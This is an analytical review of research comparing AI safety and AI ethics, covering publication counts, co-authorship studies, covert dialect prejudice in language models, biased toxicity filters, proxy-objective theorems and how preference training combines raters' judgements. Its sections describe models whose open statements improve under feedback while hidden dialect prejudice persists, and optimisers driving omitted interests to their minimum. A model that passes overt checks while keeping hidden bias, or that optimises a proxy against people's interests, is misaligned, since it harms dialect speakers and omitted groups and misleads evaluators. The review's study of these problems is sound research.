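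The check on where papers appear is better. Silva found 254 papers in which race was a substantial topic, and 55 per cent of them came from the three ethics conferences, which account for 2.5 per cent of the corpus. Only three of the 254 abstracts describe the racial harm in the language of safety, but this remaining check, on vocabulary, is somewhat circular, because "bias" and "fairness" are typical ethics words and it is hard to write about racial discrimination without them.

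Silva's best evidence comes from the papers among the 254 that study safety measures. These papers report that toxicity filters, and in one case alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Yet they too describe the harm as a matter of ethics. An engineer who adds a filter to make a chatbot safe has a professional reason to know whom it hurts, but may not find out from papers labelled as safety research.

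Under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, work on discrimination would count as safety research. Pooling Silva's two classes would then raise the number of safety papers that name Black communities from zero to 77, out of 6,408. Silva chose the narrow definition because AI companies use it in the policies that set out when they must act. That choice is sensible for finding out what gets called safety, but less useful for finding out what safety researchers care about.

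Silva interprets the results through the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as representative of humanity. On this view, the field reserves the word "catastrophe" for harms that would reach him. Silva said in advance which results would have counted against this interpretation. But the counts might look much the same if safety researchers wrote about models and gave equally little attention to all groups of people. Silva did not count how often they name women, children or disabled people, so it is hard to tell whether they exclude specific groups or rarely mention people at all.

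*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) draws on a wider search and concludes that AI safety is much broader than its association with human extinction suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of academic papers for work on AI or machine learning containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers after screening. They sorted these into eight groups by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, meaning bad or unusual data that leads a model to make mistakes. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that dealt directly with existential risk.

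The reviewers' search terms explain some of that breadth. "Robust" is an everyday word in machine learning, and many engineers who use it would not say they work on AI safety. Most of the breadth is also in kinds of malfunction, though one cluster of terms concerned trust, accountability, health and society. The reviewers excluded papers whose contribution was specific to a very particular application, which could easily rule out a study of one hospital or one employer. They ran the search in November 2023, and by Silva's count the number of safety papers rose from 160 that year to 1,282 in 2025.

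In both the narrow count and the broad review, very little peer-reviewed safety research is directly about extinction. Much of it is about how models work and how they fail. Critics who describe the published field as preoccupied with doomsday are therefore wrong about most of its papers.

### Who writes with whom

Safety researchers could still learn about neglected harms from colleagues who study them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate safety and ethics researchers are by mapping co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 keywords typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, then had a language model discard papers that were not mainly about either, which left 6,442. They called a paper pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics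 if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, using the keywords from all their papers.

Roytburg and Miller put homophily, the share of co-authorship ties that join two people from the same camp, at 83.1 per cent. If two camps of similar size mixed freely, about half of all ties would fall within a camp, so the division looks deep.

Part of Roytburg and Miller's result comes from their method. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, which pushes them towards the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels among authors, but shuffling also removes this built-in link between co-authors' labels, so the comparison cannot correct for it. The keyword lists also overlap. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list, so a paper that uses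 the longer phrase would match both.

A bigger difficulty is that the 83.1 per cent figure leaves out authors who are mixed by the study's own labels. They make up 51 per cent of the network, which includes only people with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties stay within their own camp. For every tie between the camps, these percentages imply about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics. That puts 4.9 out of every 5.9 ties within a camp, which gives 83.1 per cent without counting any ties to mixed authors.

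Roytburg and Miller also cannot have left out the mixed authors, because homophily would then be 100 per cent. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, since its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller must have put people who publish on both subjects into one camp or the other, but they do not give the rule they used. Their figure therefore cannot support their statement that four out of five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one side.

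They also emphasise that few people connect safety and ethics researchers. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the bridging links to 5 per cent of papers, although their detailed results concern authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, compared with 86.4 per cent when the labels are shuffled. A few people with many co-authors would connect almost any two groups in this network, so the concentration reveals little about safety and ethics in particular.

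The distances between authors are more informative. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent are connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled, which is evidence of some separation. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps. Ethics researchers are thus slightly easier to reach from safety researchers than from each other, which is hard to reconcile with two closed communities.

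Silva could match 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers. Silva's coding agreed with 81.1 per cent of their ethics labels but only 27.3 per cent of their safety labels. Most of the other papers they had labelled safety were coded as reliability or general machine learning. Claiming that safety researchers both ignore Black communities and refuse to work with ethicists would therefore combine findings about mostly different papers.

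### Four ways to treat the other field

Co-authorship doesn't show when people read and respond to each other's work without writing together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore examined the content of 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers came from the collection in their 2025 review, to which they added work, including preprints, by 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

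A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the authors deal with the other field's positions. A paper gets 1 if it never mentions the other field, 2 for a passing mention, and 3 or 4 if it discusses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far the authors combine the two fields' concerns. A 3 requires an explicit argument that the concerns are connected, and a 4 requires a joint framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes:

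| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

Disengagement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers whose full text was available. But the scores don't distinguish refusal from omission. Somebody who writes about the circuits inside a language model and has no occasion to mention discrimination gets the same lowest score as somebody who considered the question and dismissed it. The 95.4 per cent therefore mostly measures how many papers don't discuss the subject. A comparable figure for two other neighbouring fields would make it easier to interpret, since most papers in any specialism probably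 don't discuss neighbouring ones.

The coexistence label has a similar problem. It is meant for people who pursue separate agendas and acknowledge each other only rhetorically, but to earn a high integration score, they must have argued that a problem belongs to both fields. Some of the 72 papers may therefore involve more cooperation than the label implies.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the scores by hand on 272 papers: all 172 that the model had first placed in a rare mode and 100 that it had classed as disengaged. Their agreement with the model was fairly weak, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own score if they found the reason convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The earlier figures are the fairer test of the model because the two were still judging independently,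 though reading the reasons may well have corrected some of their errors. They also checked only 100 of the thousands of papers classed as disengaged, so the model could have missed a fair number that belonged in another mode.

The two fields differ in tone in the rare confrontational and bridging papers. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from ethics. Some of their authors argue that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two fields overlap most directly on value alignment, where safety researchers have methods for training models on human values and ethicists ask whose values they are. The fields hardly overlap on technical robustness, which is a topic in a fifth of the disengaged papers and in none of the bridging or confrontational ones. The 2026 paper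 also proposes five subjects for joint work.

A comparison of vocabulary in the same collection supports part of Silva's result, although the two analyses use differently selected safety papers. Racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition appear almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks appear almost only in the safety papers. Participatory methods, in which affected people help shape a system, are almost entirely missing from the safety papers.

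### How the safety community recruits and pays for its work

Conference proceedings also leave out much of how people enter the field and learn what to work on. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes safety researchers as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It traces the community's founding ideas to the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future).

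They imagine a computer science student in the United States who worries about the ethics of her field. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds web forums where people discuss how AI will shape the future. Those discussions persuade her to pursue a career reducing the risks, and she takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The people who influenced her choice of career also influence which problems she considers important.

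Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that sustain the community: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried quickly funded many projects through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed after his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived, and its members now work at technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

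This may help to explain the abstracts that Silva counted. A researcher who learned the subject through forums about advanced AI could publish for years without meeting anyone who studies welfare offices or policing. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, suggests that by building their own institutions, safety researchers escaped some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Ahmed and colleagues did not examine the ethics community in the same depth, so their work cannot show that safety is the more closed of the two. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences and shared assumptions.

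The field is also becoming less dependent on a few rich donors. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a self-published forum post that tallies grants, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 as several countries set up or funded institutes.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Public money strengthens an old complaint, usually called the distraction argument. Its proponents say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In Roytburg and Miller's summary of the argument, talent and funding are drawn away too, and the neglected harms fall mostly on marginalised communities. They also report a complaint from the engineering side that ethics researchers' advice is hard to implement.

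In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the argument into steps. The first is that talk of extinction has effects such as hype and investment in AI or a bigger public role for technology executives, and the second is that these effects distract from present harm. They think a simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT's success drew money into the industry, and the faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. They also question whether more investment would necessarily distract anybody from current harms. They accept that some distraction is possible, for example when people speak abstractly about systems that do not yet exist and openly play down present problems.

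The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential threats only. A second group's headlines covered only immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third group's covered only benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

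Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased it. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fits the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group of that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

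This is good evidence that reading about one danger does not make people worry less about another, at least over a few minutes. But five headlines are very few compared with years of news coverage, and the rating scales let people report as much worry as they liked about every danger.

A funder's budget is limited. If a grant committee with £10 million gives £8 million to research on catastrophic risk, it has £2 million left for other work, however worried its members are about biased hiring software. A minister's time and a laboratory's hiring budget are limited in the same way. But money does not simply follow attention. The forum post on safety grants estimates that interpretability has had about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses Hoes and Gilardi's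 result, also treats the effects on funding and regulation as open questions.

A proper test of the distraction argument would track budgets, appointments and regulators' working hours before and after talk of extinction became common. Silva's publication counts are a partial substitute. While the number of safety papers grew almost fortyfold, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of all papers the ten conferences accepted. Safety research does not seem to have driven ethics research out of these conferences, but the counts cannot show whether ethics research would have grown faster without it. They also do not cover what happened to companies' trust and safety teams.

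## Dialect prejudice that remained after safety training

Some of the papers in Silva's collection report that safety measures harmed speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models that produced praise when asked about Black people still attached insulting stereotypes to people who wrote in the dialect. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements kinder but left the prejudice against the dialect roughly unchanged. A developer who tested only for open racism would have thought the prejudice was going away.

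### Matched guise probing

The method comes from sociolinguistics. In a matched guise experiment, people hear the same message in two languages or dialects and then judge the speakers. Because the message is the same, any difference in the judgements reflects attitudes to the language or dialect and its speakers. Such attitudes have effects outside the laboratory. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a study in which one caller phoned the same American landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, the caller got far fewer appointments when speaking African American or Chicano English than when speaking standard English.

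Hofmann and colleagues adapted this to language models and called it matched guise probing. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". Its translation begins "I am so happy" and ends "because they feel too real". The researchers put each text into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each adjective on a list as the next word.

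For each adjective x, they then calculated an association score:

q(x) = average over all pairs of log [P(x after the dialect text) / P(x after the standard text)]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.002 after the dialect version and 0.001 after the standard one. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so this pair counts towards an association between laziness and the dialect. A score of zero would mean dialect made no difference on average. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the calculation with several prompts because small changes in wording can shift the probabilities unpredictably.

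The researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since two real job applicants would not write the same sentence. This comparison is more realistic, but the topics of the tweets may explain some of the difference. Both comparisons gave similar results overall, and the main figures combine them.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The experiment covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All are now outdated, and the newest was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

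The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies between 1933 and 1969 in which American students chose words to describe ethnic groups, and from a 2012 repeat. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect. They were also among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The students also chose some favourable words, such as "musical", whereas the models added "dirty", "rude" and "aggressive".

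Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people. That comparison is not quite fair, because the students in those experiments answered a questionnaire that named a racial group, while the models responded to a dialect. A proper comparison would require showing people the same tweets and giving them the same list of adjectives.

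When the researchers replaced the adjectives with occupations, the models associated the dialect least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and with music and comedy. An occupation's association with the dialect accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in occupational prestige.

Two further tests were hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was one of the tweets. In the first, the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime, and the researchers checked whether the model gave "convicted" or "acquitted" the higher probability. The models favoured conviction for 68.7 per cent of the dialect texts and 62.1 per cent of the standard ones. In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence. The models favoured death for 27.7 per cent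 of the dialect texts and 22.8 per cent of the standard ones. T5 was the only model that did not show this difference, and its vocabulary lacked the words needed for the first test.

Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and deliberately corrupted text to test whether the models reacted badly to any unusual spelling or grammar. Neither could account for the results. When they tested eight features of African American English separately, including "finna" for something about to happen, each evoked the stereotypes to some degree.

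### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of safety training by comparing GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. They measured overt stereotypes by mentioning Black and white people in the prompt, and covert ones by using the two dialects. Favourability is the average rating of the top five adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Strength is how much more the model associates the group with the 1933 stereotypes than with other adjectives.

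| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt favourability | 0.221 | 1.047 |
| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 |
| Overt strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Covert strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |

Both overt measures improved by more than chance would explain, and neither covert measure changed significantly. In their discussion, Hofmann and colleagues say that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. The table doesn't support that, because the rise from 0.153 to 0.187 could easily be due to chance. The gap between the overt and covert results did grow.

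The comparison used nine prompts and one pair of commercial models, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Any other difference between the two models would also look like an effect of the feedback.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that because people mostly recognise open racism, developers filter it out of the training text and raters mark it down. Far fewer people notice when a judgement depends on dialect, and common collections of feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. The model therefore keeps the associations it picked up from web text, some of which parodies Black speech. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by studying what raters penalise.

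In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by training one model, Llama 3 8B, themselves. They used three methods of preference training, based on judgements about which answers were helpful and harmless. None changed the model's covert dialect prejudice much.

However, the pattern differed from the one in the older models. Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with the dialect, and neutral traits with standard English. When the prompts named African Americans, the top adjectives were unfavourable on average, so the contrast between open praise and hidden insult did not reappear. Barnhart and colleagues also used a low-compute form of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. They accept that nobody had designed the feedback data to remove dialect prejudice. Their experiment is good evidence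 that ordinary preference training does not fix the problem by accident, but little evidence about whether training designed to fix it would work.

Preference training may even add to dialect prejudice. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. Their accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4 per cent lower on average for texts in African American English, and they often scored these texts below standard English ones. Training a chatbot on those scores would reward it for avoiding the dialect.

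### Newer models and other dialects

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find the effect, but its size depends heavily on the model and on how researchers ask the question. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. It asked the models for written ratings of each tweet on 12 traits, so the study tested their output as well as the underlying probabilities.

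When the models rated one tweet at a time, they rated the standard version more favorably on nearly every trait, but most of the differences were small to moderate. The gap widened when both versions appeared in the same prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half, although some versions of Llama showed no consistent increase. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare people directly, so tests that present one text at a time may understate the risk.

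The separate ratings differed most for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, and least for determination. A low sophistication rating may partly mean that the model treats the tweet as informal, which is a milder fault than treating its author as lazy.

Models differed widely in a much smaller replication. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, gave three models 15 pairs of dialect and standard sentences and asked whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the 15 dialect sentences and split almost evenly on the standard ones. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference on that question, though both used "lazy" more often for the dialect. The pairs were loosely matched, with one supposedly standard sentence containing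 "ain't" and one dialect sentence turning "exhausted" into "tired as hell".

Abdullah and Orji studied dialect prejudice in housing, and added two Nigerian varieties to test whether race or prestige explains it. Nigerian Pidgin is widely spoken but has low status, while Nigerian Standard English is used in schools and institutions. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than the American standard when the prompt was about screening a tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer, as with a roommate. Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from nationality and race. However, the Nigerian sentences may differ from what Nigerians would write, because a language model wrote them, although two native speakers checked them.

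The effect extends beyond English and beyond race. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, including Hofmann, tested ten models on Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects, including Bavarian. When GPT-5 Mini had to match two writers with two jobs, it gave the dialect writer the job needing less education about 95 per cent of the time. Because the model had to choose, a slight but consistent preference would produce a figure that high. Within each family of models, the larger version was usually more biased.

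Bui and colleagues found that telling a model that someone writes in a dialect usually made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models in side-by-side comparisons. Both teams present this as contrary to the 2024 result, but Hofmann and colleagues' overt test named a race rather than a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models insulting Black people, but they have probably paid little attention to prejudice against Bavarians. The German result therefore fits the proposed explanation, since training would address only the prejudices developers have in mind.

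The newest commercial models in these studies are GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models from 2025, so the studies don't show how the largest current models behave.

### Filters that flag harmless posts

Software that detects toxic text had the same trouble with dialect before chatbots were common. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or abuse. Classifiers from all five tended to flag tweets in African American English at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard English. Davidson and colleagues warned that such systems could penalise groups that are often the targets of abuse.

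A higher rate of flags does not by itself prove that the flagged tweets were harmless. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that no dataset had labels for both toxicity and this dialect. It therefore treated a sample of 20,000 tweets associated with African American users as entirely non-toxic, because hate speech is rare. A few of the tweets counted as false alarms may have been toxic, but probably not enough to explain a large gap. According to *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), the result is that Black authors' speech is suppressed more often than other people's.

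In this case, the safety measure itself causes the harm. A platform that judges its filter by how much abuse it catches can improve its score by making the filter stricter, but a stricter filter also removes more people's ordinary posts. The filter could in principle be corrected, though Abdullah and Orji cite a 2021 study in which standard debiasing methods did not remove the disparity.

### Hypothetical trials and possible fixes

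The 2024 experiment involved no real defendants. Hofmann and colleagues say they constructed the tasks and left out all other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect. The models favoured conviction 62 per cent of the time on the basis of an unrelated tweet, so the percentages are no guide to what would happen in a court. The researchers also read the verdicts from probabilities, partly because they would have had to bypass some models' safeguards to get written ones. A user who simply asked for a verdict might have been refused.

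The objection is weaker for hiring, because Hofmann and colleagues report that automated systems already analyse applicants' social-media posts, and the later studies found biased ratings and job choices in ordinary written answers. But none of these experiments tested a screening system that an employer or landlord was using. Submitting matched applications in two dialects to such a system would show whether anyone is losing interviews or homes because of their dialect.

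Safety researchers can also reply that they can train against an effect once someone can measure it. Kondapally and colleagues tried this by training Llama to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. The gap between the scores shrank for half of the traits, and the results were mixed when the two tweets appeared side by side. Their paper is inconsistent about what improved. The introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the successes, but the results section reports that the gaps for both grew. Instructing the models to be fair sometimes worked better than training, but less reliably.

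Ullasci and colleagues had one model criticise another's answer before a final revision, which reduced the bias in all three models they tested, as judged by a language model. Sharese King, one of Hofmann's co-authors, told UChicago News that "we don't have a solution yet" (*AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*). Later attempts are more encouraging, but they are only partial solutions.

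If this kind of training worked well, it would be a technical remedy that required no change in the institutions using the model. Somebody would still have to decide which dialects to test and find speakers to check the sentences. Barnhart and colleagues point out a further limit, which is that dialect prejudice is relatively easy to measure because the differences show up in writing, while many other groups have no such marker that a researcher could add or remove.

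## Whose preferences a model is trained on

The effect of preference training depends on whose judgements a developer collects and how the developer combines them. If raters do not notice dialect prejudice, for example, training on their judgements will not remove it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when it does harm to optimise a goal that covers only part of what a designer wants. They were writing about a single designer, but their work gives a mathematical reason to worry about leaving people out.

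### The cost of an incomplete objective

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. She gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot then maximizes the proxy objective by any available means.

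Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

A stronger result holds under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse for the person than any level she might name. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall very low. If both hold, the robot will eventually leave her worse off than the level she named, whichever attributes she put in the proxy and however the robot optimises it.

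For example, they model a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they optimise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens if the designers optimise any other pair of attributes.

### Omitted groups

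According to Stanford HAI, Hadfield-Menell offered another interpretation at the 2023 Stanford workshop on sociotechnical safety. Each attribute can stand for something that a different group of people cares about. The proof stays the same, but it now implies that a group whose interests are missing from the objective will lose what it already has and miss out on any gains.

Suppose that three groups each want a different good and that there are nine units to share. Each group values its good at the square root of the amount it gets, so the first units matter most. If each group has three units, the total value is 3 × √3, or 5.20. Now suppose a designer optimises a proxy that counts only two of the groups. The proxy is highest when those two groups get 4.5 units each and the third gets none. The designer sees the proxy rise by more than a fifth, from 3.46 to 4.24, but the true total falls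 from 5.20 to 4.24 because the third group loses more value than the other two gain.

Counting the third group at half weight would avoid most of this loss. The best division would then be 4, 4 and 1, with a true total of 5.

The total can also rise while the third group loses everything. If half of the nine units had been idle at the start, each group would have had 1.5 units, for a total of 3.67. Moving to 4.5, 4.5 and 0 would raise the total to 4.24. Hadfield-Menell's interpretation therefore needs only the first result, that missing attributes fall to their minimum. The stronger result does not cover this example, because a square root cannot fall below zero and so the total has a lower limit.

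In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth criticises the condition behind the stronger result for this reason. It excludes every case in which value has a floor, although optimising a proxy can clearly do harm there. It also admits cases in which optimising the proxy leaves people better off, because the missing attribute reaches its minimum before the loss becomes serious. Neth's simpler condition is that some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, optimising the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now. The equal division of nine units meets this condition, because the best total with nothing for the third group is 4.24, but the division with idle units does not meet it.

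These calculations assume that the goods are separate, and some people at the workshop pointed out that the conclusion might not hold if the goods are linked. Suppose the third group gets half a unit of benefit from every unit that goes to the first, as it might from cleaner air next door. When the designer ignores the third group, its value still falls, from 2.12 to 1.5, but the total rises from 5.59 to 5.74. If the third group benefited fully from everything the other two groups received, it would lose nothing. A link can also make matters worse, for instance if the first group's good is a factory that pollutes the third group's air.

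Some reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) doubted how far its results apply to real systems, according to a summary of their comments on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One reason for doubt is that the results describe what happens in the long run, and people often stop or change a system long before then.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the objective as a remedy. The person could keep revising the proxy while the robot works, or the robot could leave every attribute missing from the proxy as it found it. They prove that combining the two can reach the best possible state if the proxy always includes the attributes that currently matter most and least to her per unit of resource. Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute to do this, and that people use proxies because they cannot. The objection is weaker when the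 attributes are people's interests, because people can tell a designer that they are losing out. They still need a way to reach the designer, and the designer must be willing to change the objective.

### How preference training combines judgements

The theorem concerns interests that an objective omits. In preference training, a minority's judgements may well be in the data, and the problem is how the method combines them with everyone else's.

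Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with raters' choices between pairs of answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that these choices are not ground truth, because reasonable raters can disagree and may reward an answer for being long or sounding confident.

Developers also tell raters what to look for. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic chose the criteria "helpful, honest, and harmless" because the words were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what they wanted from an aligned AI. *Desired behaviors*, a study of the ethical ideas in this research, calls that justification circular. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the same criteria with small changes.

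Developers then fit the reward model to the raters' choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between the rewards of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted probability of 50 per cent of being chosen by a rater. The larger the gap between the rewards, the higher the probability for the response with the higher reward. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

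Finally, developers train the chatbot on these rewards. In the standard version, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The penalty weight, β, controls how far training can change the chatbot. Under the usual measure of distance, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

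Suppose that 80 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 20 per cent prefer B. The odds are 4 to 1, so the reward gap that reproduces them is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model's behaviour depends on the penalty weight:

| Penalty weight β | Odds of A to B | A appears | B appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
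| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

With the smallest penalty, the minority, a fifth of the raters, would see their preferred answer about once in 250 replies. An engineer might reduce the penalty to get more benefit from the reward model, without thinking of it as a decision about minorities. Stronger optimisation drives the frequency of the minority's answer towards zero, much as it did the third group's good, even though the minority took part in the rating.

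The method also doesn't record how strongly people feel. Answer A might be a joke that the 80 per cent find slightly funnier than B and the 20 per cent find humiliating. If each member of the majority gains one point from A and each member of the minority loses ten, the net loss across 100 raters is 120 points. But each rater only chooses A or B, so the data would look the same if everyone's preference were mild.

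The formula infers a kind of preference strength from how consistently people choose one answer over another. People who are almost indifferent will choose each answer about half the time, so the formula gives the two answers similar rewards. But once developers pool the choices, a population of uncertain people can look the same as two groups that firmly disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs of answers cannot reveal distinct types of rater. Developers would need rankings of at least three answers to identify them.

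*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) both connect the method to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another. With more than two answers, the result can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B gets 140 points and A gets 120. If raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model will score B highest.

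In that example, the method ranks an answer that everyone can tolerate above the majority's favourite. This can help a minority, but only if many other people rank its preferred answer second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that averaging can still smooth away rare but important preferences, and that raters who understand the rule could manipulate it through their labels.

### Rules from focus groups

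Some developers also write rules for a model to follow, and can consult people about them. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked members of four historically marginalised groups in the United States what a chatbot should and should not say. All six researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

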